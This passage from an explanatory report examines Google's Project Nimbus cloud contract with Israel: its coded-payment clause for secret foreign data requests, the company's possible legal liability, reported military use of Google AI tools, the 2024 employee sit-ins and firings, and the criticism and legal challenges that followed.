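Israel also worried that foreign courts would demand its data. Keeping the data in Israel does not fully prevent this, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement compel US cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad. The contract requires Google to tell Israel about a foreign request as early as possible and to "Reject, Appeal, and Resist" it. But courts often add a gag order, which forbids the company from telling its customer.

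The October 2025 investigation found that the contract requires a coded payment, called "special compensation", when Google gives a foreign country Israeli data under a gag order. The company sends Israel a four-digit sum in shekels, made up of the country's international dialing code followed by zeros. For example, if an Italian court ordered Google to hand over a ministry's files in secret, Google would have to pay Israel 3,900 shekels within 24 hours of handing them over, because Italy's dialing code is 39. Finance Ministry officials who know the code could then tell that Italy has the data. If Google concludes that the gag order forbids even this signal, it must pay 100,000 shekels (about $30,000), which reveals that some country has obtained data but not which one.

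A former US government lawyer told the Guardian that the arrangement "seems awfully cute" and doubted that a court would be sympathetic. Other experts thought it might satisfy the letter of the law but not its spirit. Israeli officials had also noted that their demands "might collide" with US law and force a company to break either the contract or the law.

Google called it "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations in the United States or any other country. Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law "baseless". Neither denied that the clause exists. Google declined to discuss which of Israel's demands it had accepted and did not answer when asked whether it had ever used the code. The denials and the documents could both be accurate if Google signed the clause but would refuse to follow it where that was illegal.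 The investigation did not identify any payment made under the code.

### Why Google's liability is uncertain

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, reviewed parts of the 2021 report for The Intercept. He thought Google had recognized the risk of abuse and knew it would have little ability to detect or reduce it, and he compared the deal to "a blank check". Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, saw in the report "at least the awareness of the likelihood of violations".

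Signing the contract before the war in Gaza may not give Google much of a defense. Andreas Schüller of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights argued that a company has to respond as the risk of misuse grows, and that its legal exposure rises if it does nothing.

Besides awareness, a court would have to consider how foreseeable the crimes were and how directly Google's services contributed to them. No public evidence ties a Google service to a specific crime. There is also essentially no precedent on whether supplying software to an army that commits atrocities makes the supplier complicit.

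It is also unclear who could bring a case, and where. Human rights obligations under international law bind states, not companies. Google executives could in theory face criminal charges over a war crime, possibly at the International Criminal Court. The lawyers discussed civil suits in the United States under the Alien Tort Statute, but the Supreme Court's Cisco decision has since ruled out claims under that law for aiding abuses. According to the Asser Institute, the liability Castellanos-Jankiewicz had in mind would arise under domestic law, so the outcome would depend heavily on the country.

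### Military use of Google's services

The Israeli military is a potential user of Nimbus, and state arms makers are customers too. Biddle (2024), in *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon*, reported that Israel requires its leading arms makers to use the two companies' clouds. Israel Aerospace Industries, a state-owned weapons manufacturer, is a confirmed customer. It is much less clear how the military uses the services, and the main reports concern different products.

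| Reported activity | Product | Under Nimbus? |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting for the Defense Ministry, March 2024 | Google Cloud | Yes |
| AI access for the ministry and the IDF, 2023–2024 | Google's Vertex and Gemini | Not established |
| Help with analyzing aerial footage, July 2024 | Google's Gemini | Not established |
| Face recognition in Gaza | Google Photos | No |
| Upload of 3.5 million photographs, early in the war | Amazon's Rekognition | Not established |

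The Israeli commander whose presentation EFF cited was Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, head of the army's Center of Computing and Information Systems. She spoke on July 10, 2024, at the "IT for IDF" conference near Tel Aviv, where she credited the technology companies with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. Abraham (2024) revealed her remarks in *'Order from Amazon'*, and Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza* described them as the army's first public confirmation that it used the companies' cloud services.

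She was well placed to know, but she was speaking about several companies at once. According to Data Center Dynamics' summary of Abraham's investigation, the army mainly used Amazon to store surveillance data and obtained AI tools from Google and Microsoft, while it kept more critical data on government systems.

The most direct evidence about Google comes from internal documents described in *Google rushed to sell AI tools to Israel's military after Hamas attack* (The Washington Post, January 2025). Within weeks of October 7, 2023, a Google employee escalated requests from the Defense Ministry for more access to Vertex, a service that lets customers apply AI to their own data, and warned that the military would otherwise turn to Amazon. Other employees requested AI access for the IDF in the spring and summer of 2024. In November 2024, an employee asked for access to Gemini, Google's family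 of AI models, because the IDF wanted to build an assistant that could process documents and audio.

These documents are good evidence that Google staff helped the military get AI tools during the war. They do not show how the military used the tools, and an assistant for documents and audio could be used on meeting notes as easily as on intercepted calls. Google declined to comment. The Washington Post also quoted Gaby Portnoy, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, who said in early 2024 that thanks to Nimbus "phenomenal things are happening during the fighting". Portnoy refused to elaborate and did not distinguish Google from Amazon, but his remark still casts doubt on the impression that Nimbus has little to do with combat.

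The March 2024 consulting deal is easier to connect to the contract, but it does not show that Google's consultants worked on weapons or intelligence.

The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) reports a more specific allegation. A former Google employee complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about a July 2024 support request. The request came from an IDF email address under the name of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company that the complaint describes as a military contractor. The customer wanted Gemini to identify drones, armored vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. Google support staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, and the customer later reported that the problem had resolved itself.

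Google replied that it had given only "standard, help desk information". It also said the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, which made "any meaningful usage" impossible. The claim about usage is overstated. The Post noted that Google's video intelligence service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute. At those prices, which may differ from Gemini's, $200 a month would pay for about 39 hours of footage, including the free minutes. That is enough to test a system properly, though hardly enough to run an army's drone surveillance.

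The complaint offers no specific evidence that the footage came from Gaza, and the account may not have been part of Nimbus. But identifying soldiers and armored vehicles from the air is relevant to weapons or intelligence. If the documents are genuine, someone using an IDF address was trying out Google's AI for the kind of work that Google says Nimbus is not directed at.

Sources also disagree about how much the military uses Nimbus. Israeli security sources told +972 and its partners that the army had made "extensive use" of infrastructure built for the project, including the data centers. Globes, however, reported in October 2025 that the IDF was far from having moved to Nimbus and still relied largely on Microsoft. These accounts could both be true if the army used Nimbus heavily for some tasks but kept most of its work elsewhere. By May 2026, Globes was citing estimates of a substantial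 shift toward Google and Amazon.

### Google Photos and Amazon's face recognition

Google Photos should not count as evidence of what the Nimbus contract allows, because anyone can use this consumer service without a government contract. *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Israel's face recognition program in Gaza, which used Google Photos, had at times "wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants". These errors still raise a question for Google, because its human rights statement covers all its products.

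The largest reported case of face recognition on a commercial cloud involves Amazon. On November 16, 2026, the Guardian reported that the IDF had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data center near Tel Aviv early in the war. The IDF wanted to analyze them with Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, for a face recognition project. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, the IDF also reportedly used Rekognition to look for hostages and terrorism suspects.

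An army department called Rolling Stone sent the photographs. According to Perspektif's *İsrail'in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon'un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026), the department is named after a central database on Palestinians that holds family details, property records, work permits, checkpoint crossings and photographs taken for identity cards at age 16. The army also photographed displaced people at checkpoints in Gaza, but it is not known how many of those pictures were in the upload. ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026) pointed out that the Guardian's article did not show the leaked documents.

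The Jerusalem Post did not say whether the upload took place under Nimbus. An Amazon data center near Tel Aviv fits the contract's requirement to keep data in Israel, and the army reportedly uses Nimbus data centers, so a connection is plausible but unproven. Either way, the report is not evidence that Google did the same.

Amazon responded that it has no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud, but the leaked documents indicate that the military told Amazon in early 2024 what it wanted to do with the photographs. Google's support staff likewise learned from the CloudEx request what the customer wanted Gemini to find. A cloud company can therefore learn what its customers are doing from requests for help, even if it cannot look inside their files.

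## Employee protests, the 2024 firings and outside critics

Google and Amazon workers opposed Project Nimbus almost three years before EFF addressed it. In October 2021, a group of them published a letter in the Guardian calling on both companies to withdraw from the contract and end their ties with the Israeli military. By their count, more than 90 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed it internally. They withheld their names because they feared retaliation.

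The letter grew into No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign to end the contract. Two Palestinian rights organizations, the Muslim-led MPower Change and Jewish Voice for Peace, support it. In June 2024 the campaign announced that more than 1,100 students and young workers had pledged not to take jobs at Google or Amazon while Nimbus continued.

Google told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that the organizers "largely don't work at Google". That description fits a December protest outside the company's San Francisco offices, where only a few of the protesters were employees, but not the April 2024 sit-ins, where the people police arrested were Google workers. KQED also quoted chief executive Sundar Pichai, who called Google "a partner to like-minded governments that share democratic values" and said the company did not see that role "in a geopolitical context".

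### The first departures

Ariel Koren, a marketing manager who had helped organize the opposition at Google, resigned in August 2022. She said Google had retaliated against her for her activism by telling her to move to Brazil within 17 days or lose her job. Google replied that it had investigated and found no retaliation, and that the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labor law at private companies, had dismissed her complaint.

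In March 2024 a Google Cloud engineer interrupted a Google executive at an Israeli technology conference in New York, shouting that they refused to build technology for genocide. Google fired the engineer within days. Anochie (2026) reported that a former Google software engineer sued the company in a California state court on May 19, 2026, apparently over this incident.

### The sit-ins of April 16, 2024

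Employees occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, for nearly ten hours and broadcast the protest online, according to Fortune (2024). In Sunnyvale, more than a dozen employees went to the executive floor and entered the unlocked, empty office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, according to Legal Newsline's summary of a federal judge's later order. They taped up a banner telling him to drop Project Nimbus. Other signs read "end worker retaliation" and "no AI for military".

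Security staff told the protesters to move to a common area on another floor. About ten left at once, while five stayed and read out their demands on a livestream. Around 3:30 p.m. security put those five on administrative leave and gave them two hours to leave the building. At 7 p.m. they again refused to leave, and police arrested and removed them. Police also arrested four people in New York, for a total of nine.

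Google fired 28 employees the next day. Within a week, the organizers put the total at about 50. Critics have since repeated that figure, sometimes without attributing it to the organizers.

A Google spokesperson called the protesters' behavior "completely unacceptable" and said they had occupied work spaces and made colleagues "feel threatened and unsafe", HR Dive reported. The company said it had "carefully confirmed and reconfirmed" that everyone it fired was "directly and definitively involved in disruption inside our buildings". No Tech for Apartheid called the firings retaliation and said some of those fired had not taken part in the sit-ins.

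Police arrested nine people, so at least 19 of the first 28 people Google fired had not been arrested. If the organizers' total of 50 firings is right, roughly 40 of those fired had not been. Some of them had presumably entered Kurian's office and left when security told them to, which Google could reasonably describe as disruption. Its case against anyone who only watched or filmed would be much weaker. Without a public list of who did what, outsiders cannot tell how many people belong in each group.

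### What US labor law protects

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their pay, treatment and other conditions of work, whether or not they have a union. It does not clearly protect protests over an employer's choice of customers. That is probably why the fired workers, in their NLRB charge quoted by Claims Journal, described their protest as "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work". The sign about retaliation supports that description, but the banner about Nimbus does not obviously support it.

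The form of the protest also complicates the workers' claim to legal protection. The Supreme Court ruled in *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939) that an employer may fire workers who seize its property, even when they have a legitimate grievance. Occupying an executive's office for ten hours is far less serious than occupying a factory, but Google can still argue that the five who refused to leave lost whatever protection they had. That argument does not apply to people who left when asked.

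*Google, LLC* (2024), the NLRB's public case page, gives the charge's filing date as April 29, 2024. In May 2026, the page still listed the case as open, with no ruling.

An earlier case could have settled whether the law covers protests of this kind. Google fired four employees in November 2019 after they protested its work with US Customs and Border Protection, among other things, according to Brightmine's *NLRB Files Complaint Against Google for Illegally Spying On, Firing Employees*. The National Labor Relations Board prosecuted Google, and the trial was in its third week when Fortune (2021) reported on it. The hearings then stopped because of a dispute over whether the board could make Kent Walker, Google's legal chief at the time, testify. Google settled with six current and former employees in March 2022, so the judge never ruled (Reuters, 2022).

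The fired Nimbus protesters also filed a proposed class action on April 11, 2025, which Law360 lists as *Anderson et al v. Google LLC* (2025). The workers rely mainly on a different law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids employers to punish people for opposing discrimination at work. They say they were protesting discrimination against Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees as well as Google's business with Israel.

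Google asked for dismissal, arguing that the law did not protect such disruptive conduct. On September 18, 2025, Judge Beth Labson Freeman let the Title VII claim proceed because its outcome depends heavily on facts not yet established. She dismissed claims under San Francisco's police code and New York's laws, the latter because none of the plaintiffs lived or worked for Google in New York, according to HR Dive. A judge must assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' account is true, so she did not find that Google had retaliated.

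Neither federal law protects opposition to Nimbus alone. The workers have to show that they were also protesting their own treatment, and a court could accept that without judging the contract. The 2026 state suit may come closer to the dispute over Nimbus itself, because the engineer relies on California laws that protect employees' political speech.

Two other cases are unresolved. Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026) reported on July 31 that one former employee's suit could go forward in part. Booth (2026) reported in the Guardian that an AI engineer in Britain has brought a legal claim alleging dismissal over protests against Google's work with the Israeli government.

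### Dissent at Google DeepMind

In May 2024, about 200 employees of Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organizations. They made up roughly 5 percent of the laboratory's staff. The Verge Today's *Google deepmind staff call for end to military contracts* noted that the letter linked to reporting on Nimbus and on Israeli arms makers' use of Google's cloud. The signers also wrote that their concerns were not "about the geopolitics of any particular conflict". They therefore objected to military work in general, with Nimbus as their main example.

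By 2026 the dispute at DeepMind was mostly about the United States. In late April the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from Google and six other companies on its classified networks. More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal, according to Fortune (2026).

On May 5, DeepMind workers in Britain asked management to recognize two unions. One of them, the Communication Workers Union, told AFP that the workers wanted to end "use of Google AI by Israel and the US military" (*Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, 2026). The union said 98 percent of its members at DeepMind had backed the bid. Union members tend to favor recognizing their union, so the vote is weak evidence of support among the rest of the laboratory's staff.

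Several DeepMind employees resigned over military sales that autumn. Biddle (2026) interviewed one of them, Sofia Liguori, for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Liguori, a research engineer, had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. She first questioned her role at the company when she learned about Nimbus. She stopped working the day after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Her objections went well beyond the two contracts. In her farewell letter, she wrote that the race to deploy AI agents "will definitely be a net evil".

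The other resignations have even less to do with Nimbus specifically. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow* (2026) described researchers who feared that rapid targeting would leave people too little time to oversee it. וולמן (2026) reported in *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה*, on the Israeli news site ynet, that others were leaving and that many employees were afraid to speak because their contracts forbid public criticism of the company. Google responded that all its contracts comply with its AI Principles, including human oversight, and repeated its usual statement about Nimbus.

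These departures are good evidence that some of the people who build Google's AI do not trust the company's safeguards for military customers. Outsiders learn nothing new from them about how Israel uses the cloud, because none of the researchers has claimed to have seen how it is used.

### Civil society and the UN Special Rapporteur

A month after the firings, the human rights group HuMENA and more than two dozen other organizations called on Google to reinstate the workers and leave Nimbus. In HuMENA's *No tech for genocide* (2024), they pointed out that Google's human rights statement lets employees raise concerns with its Human Rights Program, but that the company does not protect them from retaliation. The criticism is fair, since Google says it upholds the UN Guiding Principles. The groups also wrongly described the Nimbus marketplace as selling weapons to Israel, when it sells software.

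Francesca Albanese, the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights in the Palestinian territories, named Google's parent company, Alphabet, in her 2025 report, *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide*. She wrote that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft give almost all of Israel's government access to their cloud and AI technology, and that this strengthens Israel's surveillance and military decision-making. She called on companies to end business linked to abuses and on prosecutors to investigate executives. The UN Human Rights Council appoints special rapporteurs as independent experts, so these conclusions are Albanese's and not the UN's.

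Her claim about access is well supported, since the tender opened Google's whole catalog to the Israeli government. She also concludes that the companies contribute to genocide, which requires evidence of what the army did with the services, and that evidence is thin for Google. She drew on press investigations and submissions from outside groups, including one that the Abolitionist Law Center sent in November 2024. The center later helped write a legal notice to Google, so the two assessments rely partly on the same evidence.

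Israel's mission in Geneva called the report legally groundless and defamatory, and the United States imposed sanctions on Albanese in July 2025. Israel denies committing genocide and says it is defending itself against Hamas. The Washington Post reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin told employees discussing the report that the UN was "transparently antisemitic". None of these replies addresses what Albanese wrote about cloud services.

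### The legal notice of May 2026

On May 19, 2026, the Abolitionist Law Center, Tech Justice Law and the Center for Constitutional Rights warned Pichai and Kurian that Google and its officers could be liable for aiding genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. To aid a crime in this sense, a company has to know about it and give help that has a substantial effect.

The groups have plenty of evidence about what Google knew. They cite its internal warnings before the contract, years of employee protests, and the arrest warrants that the International Criminal Court issued for Israeli leaders in November 2024. Bassel El-Rewini, a lawyer at the Abolitionist Law Center, called Israel's use of the technology for abuses "entirely foreseeable" in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Google’s Aiding of Israel’s Genocide Against Palestinians Exposes Company and its Leadership* (2026). The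 groups also note that Israel announced the contract's winners shortly before it began bombing Gaza in May 2021. They could have added that this round of fighting was over by the time Google announced its part of the deal on May 25.

But the groups overstate an important ruling by the International Court of Justice. They write that the court found it plausible in January 2024 that Israel was committing genocide. Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time, later explained that the judges had found only that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide. The court has yet to decide whether Israel violated that right. Google could still be liable for aiding war crimes even if the genocide charge failed.

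The notice makes a weaker case on substantial effect. The groups say the Israeli military has admitted that it could not have sustained the speed and scale of its campaign without cloud and AI companies, including Google. The public remarks closest to such an admission, by Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, did not single out Google.

Besides the army's use of Google Photos, the groups cite two activities outside Nimbus:

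- Google ran Israeli government advertisements, including one that denied there was a shortage of food in Gaza during what UN agencies had confirmed was a famine.
- In October 2023 it switched off live traffic data in Israel and Gaza on Google Maps and Waze, which the groups say helped the army hide its movements.

Google's decision to turn off live traffic data is poor evidence of complicity, because it did the same in Ukraine in 2022 and described the step as a way to protect civilians. The misleading advertisements raise a serious question about Google's advertising rules, but running them is very different from helping an army choose targets.

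The legal position also changed five weeks later. The groups had listed the Alien Tort Statute and the Torture Victim Protection Act first among their grounds for civil claims, and the Supreme Court's Cisco decision in June closed both to claims of aiding abuses. What remains is harder to use:

- **State law:** victims could sue for wrongful death, assault or unfair business practices, but would need to connect a particular injury to Google's services.
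- **Criminal law:** US genocide and war crimes statutes need a federal prosecutor willing to bring a case. The International Criminal Court can try individual officers but not companies.
- **European data protection law:** fines can reach 4 percent of annual turnover, which the groups put at over $16 billion for Google. With the Nimbus data centers in Israel, though, this law may not reach the contract.

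### The shareholder proposal and the Anti-Defamation League

Alphabet shareholders challenged the company's Israeli defense work as early as 2022. For the annual meeting of June 6, 2025, they proposed that Alphabet investigate whether Nimbus was contributing to human rights abuses in conflict zones.

The Anti-Defamation League, a US Jewish organization that campaigns against antisemitism, urged Alphabet to vote the proposal down. Gizmodo's *Anti-Defamation League Pushes Google to Reject Review of Human Rights Abuses* quoted a letter in which the group's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, called the proposal "a thinly disguised ploy to weaken Israel's national security". He linked it to the movement to boycott Israel and argued that it would press Alphabet to withhold technology that Israel needs to defend itself.

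Greenblatt has a point about where a review could lead. No Tech for Apartheid wants the contract canceled whatever a review finds, and under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that finds serious harm is supposed to act on it. A critical report would increase the pressure on Google to limit what it sells to Israel. But the motives of some supporters don't make the question a bad one, and a review could also clear the company.

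Greenblatt's description of the technology as "vital" to Israel's self-defense is also hard to reconcile with Google's position that Nimbus is not directed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. If Google is right, a review of Nimbus should pose little danger to Israel's defense, whereas Greenblatt's description, if accurate, gives shareholders more reason to want one.

The proposal failed. It had almost no chance of passing without the support of founders Brin and Larry Page, whose special shares give them a majority of the votes. The result is therefore weak evidence of what Alphabet's other investors think.

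### How the demands differ from EFF's

The critics rely on much of the same evidence as EFF but want different things from Google, some of which the Nimbus contract appears to forbid.

| Who | Demand | Does the contract stand in the way? |
|---|---|---|
| No Tech for Apartheid; HuMENA | End Nimbus | Yes |
| DeepMind union members | End Israeli and US military use of Google's AI | Yes, for services under Nimbus |
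| Albanese | End business linked to abuses; investigate executives | Yes for the first; prosecutors decide the second |
| Authors of the legal notice | End services used in violations; publish an independent investigation; compensate victims | Yes for the first; probably not for the others |
| Shareholders, 2025 | Investigate whether Nimbus helps abuses | Probably not |
| EFF | Publish an independent assessment; explain how Google enforces its principles; suspend services at a credible risk | Yes for suspension; probably not for the rest |

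EFF's position is closest to the shareholders', although EFF also wants Google to promise to act on what it learns. It has not asked Google to abandon Nimbus altogether, and its case rests on Google's promises, so it does not have to prove that anyone committed a crime. The workers' campaign does not have to prove a crime either, since an employee can refuse on moral grounds to help an army, but its supporters do need to justify the disruption to Nimbus's civilian users.

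The legal groups have the hardest task because they need to show what role Google's services played in Gaza, largely from records they do not hold. A court could order Google to hand over those records if a lawsuit proceeded far enough. An independent investigation could examine them without a lawsuit, but only if Google agreed to give investigators access.
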